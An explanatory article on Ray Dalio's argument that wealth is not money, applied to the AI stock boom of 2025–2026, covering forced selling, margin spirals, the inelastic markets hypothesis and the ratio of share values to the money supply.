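# Ray Dalio's argument that wealth is not money, and the AI stock boom

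## What Dalio said about wealth and money

Ray Dalio, an American investor, argues that wealth is not money, and that stock market bubbles burst when too many owners need cash at the same time. People whose shares have gone up are wealthier, but they can't buy goods or pay taxes with shares. They have to sell them first, and when many owners sell together, the price drops. Since late 2025, Dalio has applied this argument to the boom in AI stocks, meaning the shares of the chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers that investors expect to profit from artificial intelligence.

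Dalio founded Bridgewater Associates, the world's largest hedge fund (a private investment fund for institutions and rich individuals). The Diary Of CEO's *Ray Dalio* (2026), the programme notes to a podcast interview he gave that July, puts the money Bridgewater manages at roughly $150 billion. Pringle's *‘Don’t sell just because there’s a bubble,’ says Ray Dalio* (2025) reports that he was 76 in November 2025 and that Forbes estimated his fortune at $15.4 billion.

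### The interview

British entrepreneur Steven Bartlett's podcast, The Diary of a CEO, released the interview on 30 July 2026. He and Dalio discuss bubbles for about fourteen minutes near the start. Most of the hour-and-a-half interview is about other topics, including jobs, bitcoin and gold, the decline of Britain, and the conflict with Iran.

Bartlett began by citing an earlier guest, Jeremy Grantham, who co-founded the fund manager GMO and had identified both the Japanese and dot-com bubbles before they burst. Grantham had told him that markets faced "the biggest investment bubble in American history". Dalio replied, "He's right." When Bartlett asked whether he saw the signs himself, Dalio said yes three times and called them classic.

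Dalio's central claim was that "wealth is not the same as money." A lot of people were getting wealthy, he said, "but you can't spend the wealth"; they would have to sell it, "because you can only spend money." The quotations follow the main press report, Lichtenberg (2026), *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*, which Fortune published on 4 August. The Brazilian site InfoMoney ran a Portuguese version, Lichtenberg (2026), *Riqueza não é dinheiro*, a day later. Sources that date the remarks to August are giving the date of the coverage.

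### Shares, money and credit

A share is part ownership of a company. Suppose a company has a million shares, and one last sold for $20. The company's market value is the latest price times the number of shares, or $20 million. The next day somebody buys a hundred shares at $22 each. That buyer has spent $2,200, but the market value is now $22 million. Together the owners are $2 million wealthier, though nearly all of them neither bought nor sold any shares.

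Their $2 million is a paper gain, a rise in the value of something its owner has not sold. The tax term is "unrealised gain". The owners may get $22 a share, or they may get less, and nobody will know until they try to sell. Dalio usually uses "wealth" to mean this kind of figure, the market value of what people own, whether or not they could all get that price.

Money is what settles a payment at once, mainly cash and bank deposits. A buyer can also use credit to get goods or shares today, but then owes a debt that only money can clear later. Dalio's argument relies heavily on this difference between money and credit.

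Dalio has not always defined wealth the same way. At a conference in Singapore in October 2026, he described it as the capacity to produce, or the output itself (Tan, 2026, *AI bubble may burst soon amid financing concentration, rising rates*). Under this definition, a fall in share prices destroys no wealth, because a data centre can produce as much the day after a crash as the day before. His argument about bubbles works only if wealth means market value.

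### How a bubble bursts, in Dalio's account

Dalio set the argument out most fully in an essay he posted on X on 20 November 2025, which Wallstreetcn's *Dalio interprets "When will the bubble burst"* (2025) published in full in translation. His main example there is the United States between 1927 and 1933, though he believes nearly all bubbles work the same way. Taking the essay and the interview together, the steps are these:

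1. Prices rise. Many investors buy on credit, which lets them buy shares without selling anything else to pay for them, and the rise attracts more buyers.
2. Owners borrow against what they have, to spend or to buy still more. The shares serve as collateral, an asset the lender may sell if the borrower does not repay.
3. Something makes many owners need cash at about the same time.
4. They sell shares to get it. This is forced selling: the deadline decides, whatever the seller thinks the shares are worth.
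5. Prices fall, and so does the value of the collateral behind everyone else's loans. Lenders want money back or stop lending, and borrowers who were comfortable a month earlier have to sell too.
6. Spending falls. People who are poorer and can no longer borrow buy less, and a fall in the market becomes a slump in the economy.

Much of this is standard, and few economists would dispute the fifth step. Dalio's distinctive claim is that "bubbles don't burst because people suddenly decide profits won't be high enough," in the English text that Business Today's *Watch out for a burst* (2025) quoted. He reasons that it takes years, sometimes decades, to learn whether an investment has earned back its price, so investors don't all find out at once.

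That reason is weaker than it looks, because investors do not need the final answer to sell. One poor set of results can change their expectations and move the price the same afternoon. Peter Oppenheimer of Goldman Sachs and Peter Berezin of BCA Research, both cited by Lichtenberg, think the danger is an "earnings bubble", in which share prices look reasonable relative to today's profits but those profits will not last. If they are right, AI stocks could fall a long way even if no owner is short of cash.

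Dalio's argument can be tested, which is a strength. A crash could be evidence for or against it, depending on who needed cash, why they needed it, what they sold, and who bought it at what price.

Dalio's claim that people sell because they need cash explains a crash only if somebody had to pay by a certain day. He told the broadcaster CNBC in November 2025 that people sell wealth to buy the things they need "or pay the bills you have", according to Pringle's report. Bills have due dates, but an owner who wants to buy a house while prices are high has no deadline and can wait or sell slowly. If every sale counts as a need for cash, the claim is true of every crash, because every seller ends up with cash, and so it explains nothing.

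### What makes owners need cash

Higher interest rates are the trigger Dalio mentions most. If an investor borrowed $1 million at 4% and has to renew the loan at 7%, her annual interest rises from $40,000 to $70,000, and she has to sell something if her income doesn't cover the difference. Dalio described a second effect of higher rates in a Bloomberg Television interview, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered in *Ray Dalio warns the stock market is approaching 1929 and 2000 bubble*. When long-term bonds pay more, shares lose some of their advantage over them, and investors switch to bonds. This can push share prices down even when no one needs cash.

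Debts also fall due regardless of interest rates. In the essay, Dalio calls repaying debt the most common reason for selling. Investors' margin debt, the money they had borrowed against their shares, stood at a record $1.2 trillion at the time, according to Roytburg (2025) in *Nvidia turns negative after Ray Dalio warns the latest market boom is*.

A tax on wealth that people have not sold can also force them to sell, because the bill must be paid in money and their wealth is in shares. Dalio said on CNBC that "something like wealth taxes can happen," and in the essay he estimates how much selling a national wealth tax would force. He expects pressure for such taxes because so few people own most of the shares. *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio* (Pringle, 2026) cites Federal Reserve figures showing that in the second quarter of 2026 the top 0.1% of American households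 held $16.15 trillion in shares and mutual funds, while the bottom half held $0.37 trillion.

The last trigger is a growing supply of shares held by financially vulnerable buyers. "There's almost nothing that's easier to produce than stock," Dalio told Bartlett. Lichtenberg writes that Dalio sees a surge of new shares and rising interest rates as the two forces that usually burst a bubble. Money spent on new shares cannot also support the price of existing ones. Dalio also sees inexperienced people betting with borrowed money, and he compared them to people shooting craps. Some use leveraged funds, which are built to move two or three times as much as the market each day. Such buyers have little to fall back on when prices drop.

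This case fits the slogan less neatly than the others. A company that issues shares is not an owner who has to cash in, and new supply can lower the price even if no existing holder sells. The case is still consistent with Dalio's essay, where he says that a bubble bursts when the money flowing into an asset begins to dry up and holders have to sell. Those are separate events, and one may matter much more than the other in any given crash.

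### Bartlett's $100 share

The interview's clearest illustration came from the host, Bartlett, who asked Dalio to imagine someone who buys a share in an AI company for $100 and borrows $50 against it. Then everybody needs cash, and the share falls to $25. Dalio agreed that this was how it worked. Fortune's report attributes the example to Dalio, so it will often be credited to him, but it is better evidence of what he accepts than of how he explains the idea himself.

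The investor starts with a $100 share and a $50 debt, so her net worth is $50. When the share falls to $25, she still owes $50. If she sells it and gives the lender the proceeds, she still owes $25, and if she cannot pay it, the lender takes the loss.

The example describes a margin loan, a loan secured on shares, and once the price nears $50 the collateral barely covers what she owes. A real lender would normally make a margin call well before then, demanding cash or more collateral, and would sell the share if she did not provide it. One such sale would hardly affect the price, but thousands in the same week might lower it.

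Someone who bought the same share with savings has also lost $75 on paper, but he has no lender who can force him to sell, so he can wait ten years if he likes.

The example also shows an exception to the slogan. After she took the loan and before the crash, the investor had $50 to spend and still owned her share, so in a sense she spent some of her wealth without selling it. As long as lenders are willing, owners can borrow to get around the problem Dalio describes, but they take on a debt that may come due at a bad time.

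### How the argument developed

Dalio used to name fewer triggers for a bubble's collapse. At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2025, he told CNBC that bubbles do not pop until tighter monetary policy pops them, and that easing looked more likely than tightening, according to investingLive's *Dalio warns of swelling market bubble and ‘ticking time bomb’ U.S. deficit*. Taken literally, that was fairly reassuring. His essay, published within weeks, said that anything that creates a need for money could pop a bubble, including a wealth tax. In a CNBC interview that aired the same day as the essay, he still said of tight money that "we're not going to have that now", and that nothing had pricked the bubble yet. The broader list of triggers let him keep warning about the bubble without expecting tight money. It may well be more accurate, but it is also harder to disprove.

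In the essay, Dalio had already used the wording that later made headlines: "Financial wealth is of no value unless converted into money to spend" (quoted in Roytburg). He supported it with a chart of the ratio of American share values to the money supply, which he puts at its highest in at least 120 years. He explained the difference between money and wealth again in a December interview with the podcast host Nikhil Kamath, transcribed by Singju Post (2025).

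In a Bloomberg interview on 3 June 2026, Dalio made the argument in nearly the same words Bartlett's audience would hear eight weeks later. "You cannot spend wealth," he said. Teckchandani, in *Ray Dalio's warning to investors*, quotes more of the interview, including Dalio's usual example of a founder who raises $50 million at a billion-dollar valuation and becomes a billionaire. Dalio also said that the market was "close to – not at" the levels of 1929 and 2000. He based this on his own proprietary indicators of sentiment, concentration and valuation, so outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

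Dalio went further in Singapore on 7 October 2026, nearly eleven months after the essay. He said heavy borrowing was pushing interest rates up. Of the point at which a bubble begins to burst, he said, "I think we're close to that." IANS's *AI is a 'classic bubble' nearing burst* (2026) noted that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq 100, two of the main American share indexes, reached record highs that week.

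### His qualifications

On the day he published the essay, Dalio said that "a lot can go up before the bubble bursts." He told Bartlett that a bubble is "a degree thing", so there is no fixed point at which a market becomes one. He also said, "Don't sell just because there's a bubble." But he expects prices this high to lead to poor returns over the following ten years. That forecast is based on investors paying too much, and would hold even if no one were ever forced to sell.

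In a World Economic Forum video of September 2026, Dalio called AI "one of the biggest productivity-enhancing, changing-the-world forces" and a bubble in the same sentence. He thinks it is a mistake to treat the shares and the technology as one bet, because shares in a wonderful technology can cost too much.

Dalio advised Bartlett's listeners to diversify by spreading their savings over different kinds of assets, and not to try to time the market. He usually recommends some gold. He considers cash the worst place to keep savings over the long run, even though he says everybody wants it in a crash. The two views are compatible, since inflation erodes the value of cash over decades and a crash may last only months. But an ordinary saver who follows his advice will not have much cash when a crash comes.

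Bartlett told Dalio about a friend who runs an AI company and was raising hundreds of millions of dollars because he expected a downturn. The friend planned to use the money to buy struggling competitors once prices had fallen. Fortune also attributes this story to Dalio.

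## How selling for cash lowers prices when every seller finds a buyer

In Dalio's argument, owners who need cash sell their shares, and the price falls. But someone buys every share that is sold, so it is not clear why a need for cash should lower the price at all, or how a fairly small amount of selling could wipe out trillions of dollars of wealth.

### A few trades set the price of every share

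In the earlier example, the market value of a company with a million shares rose to $22 million when somebody bought a hundred of them at $22. If another hundred sell at $18 the next day, that $1,800 trade lowers the market value to $18 million. Journalists might report that investors lost $4 million. But the owners had bought their shares on different days at different prices, and nobody had ever paid in that $4 million or received it when the price fell.

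They could not have collected $22 million either, because buyers at the latest price want a limited number of shares. Suppose investors have offered to buy 100 shares at $22, another 300 at $21 and another 600 at $20. An owner who sells 1,000 shares at once gets an average of $20.50 per share, and her last sale, at $20, lowers the company's market value to $20 million. Selling 0.1% of the company has reduced its market value by 9%.

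More buyers would probably appear if she took her time, which is why large investors split their orders and trade over days or months. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (Frøseth, 2026) reviews research on how such orders move prices. The effect grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, so an order four times as large moves the price about twice as far. A seller with a deadline can't spread out her sales as easily.

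A price can also fall with almost no selling. If a company announces bad results overnight, buyers lower their offers before the market opens, and the first trade takes place at the lower price. The owners may lose billions of dollars in wealth before any of them has sold shares for cash.

### Selling does not use up money

Dalio told Bloomberg in June 2026 that "bubbles burst when wealth needs to be converted into money," as Teckchandani reported. One owner can convert her wealth whenever she finds a buyer, but all the owners together can't. When she sells $1,000 of shares, $1,000 moves from the buyer's bank account to hers, and the buyer now has wealth he can't spend. The sale doesn't change the total number of shares or the total amount of money.

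In AQR's *My Top 10 Peeves*, Cliff Asness, who co-founded the investment manager, asks people to stop saying "There is a lot of cash on the sidelines." The phrase suggests that investors are holding money that will lift the market once they move it into shares. The investment firm Cerno Capital sums up his answer as "there are no side-lines!" When an investor buys shares, the seller receives the same amount of cash that the buyer gives up. Asness was criticizing optimists, but the same logic applies in a crash, when selling shares moves cash from buyers to sellers without reducing the total.

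This objection is correct, and it rules out the most literal reading of Dalio, in which prices collapse because the buyers' money is gone. Taxes don't use money up either, since the government spends what it collects. Repaying a bank loan does destroy money, because the borrower's deposit disappears along with the debt.

But Asness's objection is about quantities, and it doesn't determine the price. Bouchaud (2021), in *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis*, quotes the economist Rich Lyons on traders who explain a rising price by saying "there were more buyers than sellers". Lyons takes this to mean only that the price had to rise to balance supply and demand. That interpretation is fair, and it also answers Asness. If an owner must sell by Friday and nobody wants her shares at $22, the price has to fall until somebody does.

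How far the price falls depends on the other investors. If many of them consider a 1% discount a bargain and have money to spare, it will fall by about 1%. If most of them are unable or unwilling to buy more, it may have to fall much further to attract enough buyers. Economists measure this willingness to buy with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which investors increase the number of shares they want when the price falls by 1%.

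### The inelastic markets hypothesis

In the standard models of finance, a share is worth the dividends it will pay in future. If a seller in a hurry pushes the price below that, other investors readily swap bonds for shares until the gap closes. In such a model, a government fund could buy a tenth of the American stock market and raise prices by only about half a percent.

*In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) argues that buying and selling moves share prices far more than many economists expect. The paper estimates that if a fund sold $1 billion of bonds and bought American shares with the money, the total value of American shares would rise by about $5 billion. A sale of the same size would lower it by as much. Gabaix and Koijen call this the inelastic markets hypothesis. Before they released the paper, they asked other economists how such a purchase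 would affect the total value, in two surveys that drew 294 replies. The median answer in both was that it would not change.

The paper's reasoning starts from the fact that institutions own much of the market and follow rules about how much of their money to keep in shares. In the simplest version, savers choose between two funds. One holds only bonds. The other must keep 80% of its money in shares. It owns all 80 shares in existence, worth $1 each, and $20 of bonds. The paper follows a purchase through this market, but a sale works the same way in reverse.

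Savers move $1 from the mixed fund to the bond fund. At the old price, the mixed fund would sell $0.80 of shares to keep its proportions, but the bond fund is not allowed to buy them. So the mixed fund hands over $1 of bonds and has $19 of bonds left. Under its 80% rule, its shares must be worth four times its bonds, or $76. It still owns all 80 shares, so the price must fall to 95 cents. The savers tried to take 1% out of the stock market, and the market lost 5% of its value even though no shares were traded.

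The general formula is short:

price change = net flow ÷ elasticity

Net flow is the amount investors try to move into or out of shares at the old price, as a fraction of the market's value. In the example it is −1%. The elasticity is 0.2, because the fund keeps 20% of its money outside shares and can use that money to buy shares when they get cheaper. Dividing −1% by 0.2 gives a price change of −5%. The price multiplier is one divided by the elasticity, or 5, so each dollar of net flow changes the market's value by $5.

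This definition answers the objection that every buyer has a seller. Completed purchases always equal completed sales, but the amounts people try to buy and sell at the old price can differ, and the price changes until they match.

A fund that holds only shares has an elasticity of zero. Even if its managers think shares are very cheap, they have no bonds to sell to buy more. Gabaix and Koijen estimate that investors in the American market, weighted by the shares they own, keep about 87.5% of their money in shares, which would imply an elasticity of only 0.125. But some investors buy more when shares look cheap, and some flows reverse, so their final estimate is again about 0.2.

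The economists in the surveys most often named hedge funds and broker-dealers as the investors who would absorb a large sale. Broker-dealers, which trade shares for clients and for themselves, own less than 0.5% of the market. Hedge funds own less than 5% and tend to sell in bad times, when their own investors want money back.

New shares enter the formula as a negative flow because someone has to hold them. Dalio's point about share issuance therefore fits the formula better than it fits his slogan.

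### Where the figure of $5 comes from

Comparing flows with prices directly would prove little, because good news both makes people want to buy and raises prices. Flows and prices would therefore move together even if buying had no effect on prices. Gabaix and Koijen needed purchases and sales unrelated to the news.

They used Federal Reserve data on which sectors, such as households, pension funds, insurers and foreigners, owned American shares in each quarter from 1993 to 2018. For each sector, they removed the part of its buying that moved with economic growth or with the buying of other sectors. They treated the rest as specific to that sector, the result, perhaps, of a policy change at some large pension funds. A few sectors are so big that their sector-specific buying and selling does not cancel out across the market. They then measured how far the whole market moved in the quarters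 when these big sectors bought or sold for their own reasons. This method is called granular instrumental variables.

The first estimate was a multiplier of 7.1, with a standard error of 1.9. Removing a second common influence from the data lowered it to 5.3, with a standard error of 1.1. A separate calculation from money flowing into and out of mutual funds gave about 7.7. Different choices of period and method produced figures from 3.5 to 8. The price effect still showed up a year later, but with a very wide margin of error.

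The drop from 7.1 to 5.3 is a reason for caution. The method works only if it removes everything that makes all investors buy or sell together, and any common influence left in the data would probably make the multiplier look too big. The mutual fund estimate also fell, from 10.9 to 7.7, as Gabaix and Koijen added controls, and another control might lower the figures again. Still, they kept the figure of $5 in the December 2023 revision of their paper.

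### Later estimates and critics

Dividends are a cleaner test because companies announce them weeks before paying them, so payment day brings shareholders cash but no news. Many shareholders put that cash back into shares. Hartzmark and Solomon (2025), in *Market-Wide Predictable Price Pressure*, found that the whole market rises more on days when companies pay out a lot. Returns on the fifth of days with the largest payouts were four times those on the fifth with the smallest. They estimate a multiplier of 1.9.

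Vayanos (2021), who discussed an earlier version of their paper at a conference, put the extra return at 0.06% on each of the fifty biggest payment days of the year. He noted that the effect shrinks towards the end of the year, when mutual funds pass dividends on as cash instead of reinvesting them. One would expect this if the buying itself raises prices. The multiplier is less than half of Gabaix and Koijen's, but the dividend effect is probably the best evidence that cash can move the whole market without any change in the outlook for profits.

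*Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) adapts the granular method to let investors react differently from one another. By contrast, its estimate of the elasticity is 0.05, which would mean a multiplier of 20.

Hahn, He and colleagues (2026), in *Granular Instrumental Variables*, show that one of the procedures Gabaix and Koijen proposed for this method can fail to identify the elasticity. They also point out that the usual technique needs many investor groups, while the data on the American market cover only twelve. They built a version that works with few groups, applied it to the same question, and still found that demand for shares was highly inelastic, with large differences between sectors.

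van Binsbergen, David and Opp (2026), in *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets*, make a more basic criticism. Their main example is a surprise promise by the Federal Reserve to keep an asset's price 1% higher for a year. Investors have to pay 1% more for it, but they can also sell it for 1% more at any time that year, so they have no reason to change what they own. A researcher who saw the price rise and nobody sell would conclude that investors don't care about prices. In fact they would sell heavily as soon as the support was about to end. Much of the research on elasticity relies on price changes that last, and so, they argue, it makes investors look far less responsive than they are.

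Flows still affect prices in their own model, which has no rigid funds, and a permanent purchase can plausibly have a multiplier of 2 or more. But they reject the idea of a single multiplier for all occasions. Moving a price by 1% takes about fifty times as much initial buying or selling when the change is expected to last a week as when it is expected to last a year, because traders bet much more heavily against a change they expect to reverse soon. For Dalio's argument, this means that forced selling should lower prices only slightly if everyone recognises it as temporary and somebody has the money to bet against it.

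Some critics doubt that anyone can measure elasticities from market data alone. Varma's *The Emperor Has No Identification* explains a proof by William Fuchs, Satoshi Fukuda and Daniel Neuhann. Investors choose shares based on what the shares might pay in every possible future, but the data cover only what happened. Two markets with identical records could therefore have different elasticities, and a researcher has to assume a model to tell which elasticity a market has. Koijen and his co-author Motohiro Yogo, whose work the proof mainly challenges, dispute this.

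When people move money from shares into bonds, they push interest rates down, which makes shares more attractive. *Dissecting the Aggregate Market Elasticity* (Duarte, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a model without borrowing limits or rigid investors, the lower rates exactly offset the selling, so share prices do not move. With realistic limits, the multiplier for shares is above 8, and it rises when markets are under stress. These figures come from a calibrated model and are not direct measurements, but the rise under stress matters here because forced selling usually happens at such times.

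These multipliers are all for the whole stock market. For a single company, most of the studies that Gabaix and Koijen collected find a multiplier of around 1, and Bouchaud derives a similar figure from a theory of how traders place orders. The multiplier is smaller for a single company because an investor who thinks Ford is too expensive can buy General Motors instead, while shares in general have no close substitute. Li and Lin (2023), in *Price Multipliers are Larger at More Aggregate Levels*, found that the multiplier rises steadily from single stocks to the whole market. AI stocks are a large group of companies with similar prospects, so their multiplier should be in between.

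### How much selling a 20% fall would take

Suppose all American shares are worth $70 trillion, which is roughly right for 2026. A 20% fall would take $14 trillion off their value. With a multiplier of 5, net selling of 4% of the market, or $2.8 trillion, would cause that fall. The table gives the same calculation for other multipliers. The formula is most accurate for small changes, so these results are order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

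| Source of the multiplier | Change in value per $1 of net selling | Net selling for a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Hartzmark and Solomon | $1.90 | 10.5% of the market, or $7.4 trillion |
| Gabaix and Koijen | $5 | 4%, or $2.8 trillion |
| Duarte and colleagues | about $8 | 2.5%, or $1.75 trillion |
| *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* | $20 | 1%, or $0.7 trillion |

The ordinary spending that stock gains prompt is far less than $2.8 trillion. The consultancy RSM estimates that American households spend an extra $12 billion to $17 billion for every $1 trillion that the market rises. A $14 trillion gain would therefore add about $170 billion to $240 billion of spending. Households would pay for much of it out of income. Even if they sold shares to pay for all of it, they would sell about 0.3% of the market, enough to lower prices by perhaps 1.5%.

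Frøseth works through a 1% annual wealth tax on investors who own a fifth of the market. If they sold shares to pay the whole bill, they would sell 0.2% of the market a year, and with a multiplier of 5, prices would fall 1%. Shares held by the owners of the other four-fifths would also lose value, even though those owners owe no tax. In practice, the taxpayers would cover part of the bill from dividends and savings.

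Margin loans are the biggest of these, at $1.2 trillion when Dalio published his essay in November 2025. If every borrower had to sell shares to repay the full amount, the sales would equal 1.7% of a $70 trillion market, and with the multiplier of 5, prices would fall by nearly 9%. This is an extreme case, because no crash has ever forced all borrowers to repay in full at once.

Together, the three ordinary cash needs come to a little over 2% of the market. If the multiplier is 5, selling to meet them would lower prices by about 11%, which is a correction but not a bear market. The same sales could produce a bear market if the multiplier were 10 or more, and would hardly matter if it were 2.

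Records of past crashes also don't show sales anywhere near 4% of the market. Gabaix and Koijen found that flows between groups of investors averaged no more than 0.5% of the market in the dot-com crash of 2000–2002 and the financial crisis of 2008. They also cite research showing that hedge funds sold about 0.7% of the market in total between mid-2007 and early 2009. Withdrawals by the funds' investors and limits on borrowing explain about 80% of the drop in their holdings, so this selling was mostly forced. With a multiplier of 5, it would have lowered prices by 3.5%, while American shares lost about half their value in that period. These figures leave out sales from one household to another, so the total amount of forced selling may have been higher.

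Gabaix and Koijen explain how prices can fall a lot when flows are small, but their explanation does not help Dalio's argument much. In the fuller version of their model, a loss of confidence enters the formula in the same way as a withdrawal of cash. If all investors become more pessimistic together, the price drops with hardly any trading, because no optimists are left to buy. The multiplier therefore supports the claim that selling for cash can lower prices a great deal, but not Dalio's further claim that bubbles burst for reasons other than changed expectations about profits.

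With a multiplier between 1 and 5, a 20% fall confined to AI stocks would take net selling of 4% to 20% of those companies' value. That is a smaller dollar amount than the same fall across the whole market would take, but investors could move money in from other shares if AI stocks became cheap.

### How debt adds to the selling

When investors are in debt, a small amount of selling can lead to more, because a fall in price can leave them needing cash. Suppose an investor owns shares worth $100 and owes $50, and her lender lets her owe up to 60% of the shares' value. The shares can fall to about $83 before she reaches the limit.

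After a 20% fall, her shares are worth $80 and the limit allows a debt of $48. She owes $2 more than that, but she has to sell $5 of shares to get back to the limit, because each sale reduces her collateral as well as her debt. That leaves her with $75 of shares and a debt of $45, which is 60% of their value.

She now has no room left, so she must sell another $1.50 of shares for every further dollar she loses. An owner without debt might see the lower price as a reason to buy, but her debt forces her to sell more the further the price falls.

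Her sales lower the price for everyone, including other borrowers. Suppose investors in her position own 5% of the market. After the 20% fall, they each have to sell 6.25% of their remaining stock, which comes to about 0.3% of the market. With a multiplier of 5, that lowers prices by another 1.6%. This forces a second round of sales, which lowers prices another 0.6%. The rounds keep getting smaller and add up to about 2.5%, so the 20% fall grows to about 22%.

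If such borrowers owned more than about 13% of the market, each round would be bigger than the one before. The selling would end only when the borrowers had nothing left to sell or when investors with cash bought on a large scale. With a multiplier of 2, the threshold would be about a third of the market.

Actual margin loans seem to be well below that level. If the typical borrower owes half the value of her shares, loans of $1.2 trillion are secured on $2.4 trillion of shares, or 3.4% of a $70 trillion market. Those loans alone should not send the whole market into a spiral. But the $1.2 trillion does not include every kind of borrowing against shares, and during a crash the multiplier can rise and lenders can tighten their terms.

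Tighter loan terms can force more selling than the fall in price does. If the lender in the example reacts to the 20% fall by cutting the limit from 60% to 50%, the investor has to sell $20 of shares instead of $5. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Lasse Pedersen described this process in 2009 and called it a margin spiral. Lenders ask for more protection when prices become erratic, borrowers sell to provide it, and their sales make prices more erratic still. Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguished this from a loss spiral, in which the terms stay the same and losses alone force the sales.

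Every share sold needs a buyer, and Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny explained in 1992 why the price may have to fall a long way to attract one. The people who know an asset best, and would normally pay most for it, tend to be in the same business as the seller and have similar debts, so they tend to be in trouble at the same time. The asset then goes to outsiders, who know less about it and pay less. Economists call this a fire sale. If AI stocks fell, the obvious buyers of a chipmaker's shares would be technology funds, which would already own plenty of AI stocks and might be facing withdrawals.

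Some investors buy in a crash because their rules require it. A pension fund that must keep 60% of its money in shares has to buy more when a fall in prices takes it below 60%. Such funds steady the market, but they choose when to buy, and borrowers who get a margin call may have only a day or two to raise cash.

### How to tell forced selling from a change of opinion

Forced selling and a change of opinion can both lower a share's price, and one way to tell them apart is to see whether the price recovers. An owner who sells to meet a margin call has learned nothing bad about the company, so the price should drift back up once she has finished selling. Frøseth cites a 2007 study by Joshua Coval and Erik Stafford of mutual funds whose savers had withdrawn large sums. Shares that several of these funds owned fell while the funds were selling and recovered afterwards.

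A lack of recovery is weaker evidence about why people sold. Someone who sells shares to pay a tax bill does not buy them back later, and Gabaix and Koijen found no clear reversal within a year of the flows they studied. Vayanos observed that prices moved back slowly and only in part after the dividend days. A rebound does not by itself show that the earlier selling was forced, because investors' opinions can also recover.

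Better evidence comes from assets that have nothing in common except their owners. Suppose a fund that has borrowed heavily to buy AI stocks also owns shares in a sugar producer. Doubts about AI profits give the fund no reason to sell the sugar shares, but a margin call does, because the fund can raise the cash by selling any of its holdings. A similar sugar company that the fund does not own provides a useful comparison. If only the first company's shares fall, the fund's need for cash is the likely cause, but if both fall, the cause is probably broader, such as a rise in interest rates.

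Margin loans should also shrink when borrowers have to sell, because the proceeds go to the lender. A crash in which loans barely change is hard to blame on margin calls. But loans also shrink when nervous investors choose to pay them off, so it matters whether lenders were demanding money before the investors sold. The usual American statistics on margin debt are published monthly, too seldom to show the order of events in a crash that lasts a week.

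## Whether there is too little money to cash in the wealth

Dalio thinks a need for cash is especially dangerous now because the value of American shares has grown much faster than the amount of money. He told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a lot of wealth relative to money is "a vulnerability", according to Teckchandani. His main evidence is a chart in the November 2025 essay that divides the total value of American shares by the amount of money for each year since 1900. Business Today puts the latest figure above 400%, or more than $4 of shares for every $1 of money. That is higher than in 1929, 2000 or 2021.

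Selling shares doesn't use up money, so a ratio of four to one doesn't mean that three-quarters of the shares are impossible to sell. But the ratio could affect how far prices fall, because investors who hold little money compared with their shares can't buy much when others have to sell.

### Which money and which shares

Dalio's essay doesn't define either half of the ratio, and the ratio varies greatly depending on the definitions used. The Federal Reserve's *Money Stock Measures* (2026) gives several totals for June 2026. The narrowest is notes and coins. The monetary base adds the deposits that banks keep at the Federal Reserve. M1 consists of the public's notes and coins, current accounts and savings accounts, and M2 adds small fixed-term deposits and money market funds sold to ordinary savers. The last column of the table assumes that American shares are worth $70 trillion.

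| Measure of money | Amount, June 2026 | Dollars of shares per dollar of money |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and coins | $2.5 trillion | 28 |
| Monetary base | $5.5 trillion | 13 |
| M1 | $19.8 trillion | 3.5 |
| M2 | $23.2 trillion | 3.0 |

None of these ratios is close to four. At 400% of M2 in November 2025, shares would have been worth $89 trillion, well above the value of all listed American companies at the time. Dalio's chart probably includes unlisted companies too.

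If it left them out, the record might disappear. In March 2000, listed American shares were worth roughly $17 trillion and M2 was about $4.7 trillion, a ratio of 3.6, which is higher than in mid-2026. The ratio of shares to the monetary base has fallen even more, from nearly 30 then to 13 now, because the Federal Reserve has created so much money since 2008.

If the chart does include unlisted companies, a record is plausible, but the amount of money may have little to do with it. Strategist David Kelly calculated in August 2026 that all American corporate equity, listed or not, was worth over 400% of GDP, compared with 204% at the 2000 peak, Fortune (2026) reported. Shares also made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The figure was about 27% in early 2000. Both comparisons look much like Dalio's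 chart, though neither divides by money. Shares are expensive by most measures, and dividing their value by the money supply adds little information.

Dalio also quotes a second ratio of wealth to money, 8.5 to 1, according to IBTimes UK's *Ray Dalio Says US Facing Worse Than a Recession*, which wrongly explains it as 850% more wealth than money (it would be 750% more). He may be using household net worth, which the Federal Reserve's *Recent Developments* puts at $195.9 trillion for the second quarter of 2026, or 8.5 times M2. But net worth includes houses, which few people would sell to meet a sudden bill.

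In *A long-term perspective on US money and wealth* (2020), the economist Simon Ward ran a more careful test on data going back to 1913. He assumes that people want more money when they earn more and when they own more, so he compares a broad measure of money with the square root of the product of GDP and wealth (shares, bonds and homes). Wealth has grown faster than money for a century, so a simple ratio of the two, as in Dalio's chart, tends to keep setting records. Ward's measure helps with this problem.

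Ward's measure was furthest above the level implied by the money stock before the 1929 crash and during the 1990s technology bubble, which is good evidence for Dalio's general idea. But for the end of 2024, the last year of data in Dalio's chart, Money Moves Markets' *US money supply / demand in broad balance* found only a small excess of income and wealth over money.

The result also changes when the comparison covers the whole world. Blokland, a fund manager, divides the value of shares worldwide by the world's money supply and finds that shares are far from cheap, but that their valuations are much less extreme than many commentators suggest. American companies earn profits and attract investors all over the world, so the American money supply may not be the right comparison.

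### The ratio and the next ten years

In two more charts, Dalio compares the ratio with stock returns over the following ten years. He expresses the ratio as a Z-score, its distance from the average in standard deviations, and inverts it so that expensive markets line up with poor returns. According to Business Today, the latest value implies annual returns in the low or middle single digits before inflation. After inflation they would be close to zero, which is also how Kim interprets the charts in *'There's Definitely A Bubble' In Markets, Ray Dalio Says*.

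The years from 1900 to 2024 contain only twelve ten-year periods that do not overlap. A chart with a point for the decade starting in each month would have well over a thousand points, but the decades starting in January 1950 and February 1950 share 119 of their 120 months. With twelve independent observations, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to pass the usual test for ruling out chance.

Extreme readings are even rarer. The ten years after 2021 are not over, so the forecast for a market this expensive rests mainly on what followed 1929 and 2000. If Dalio measures each reading against the average for the whole period, he is also using hindsight, since an investor in 1929 could not have known that average.

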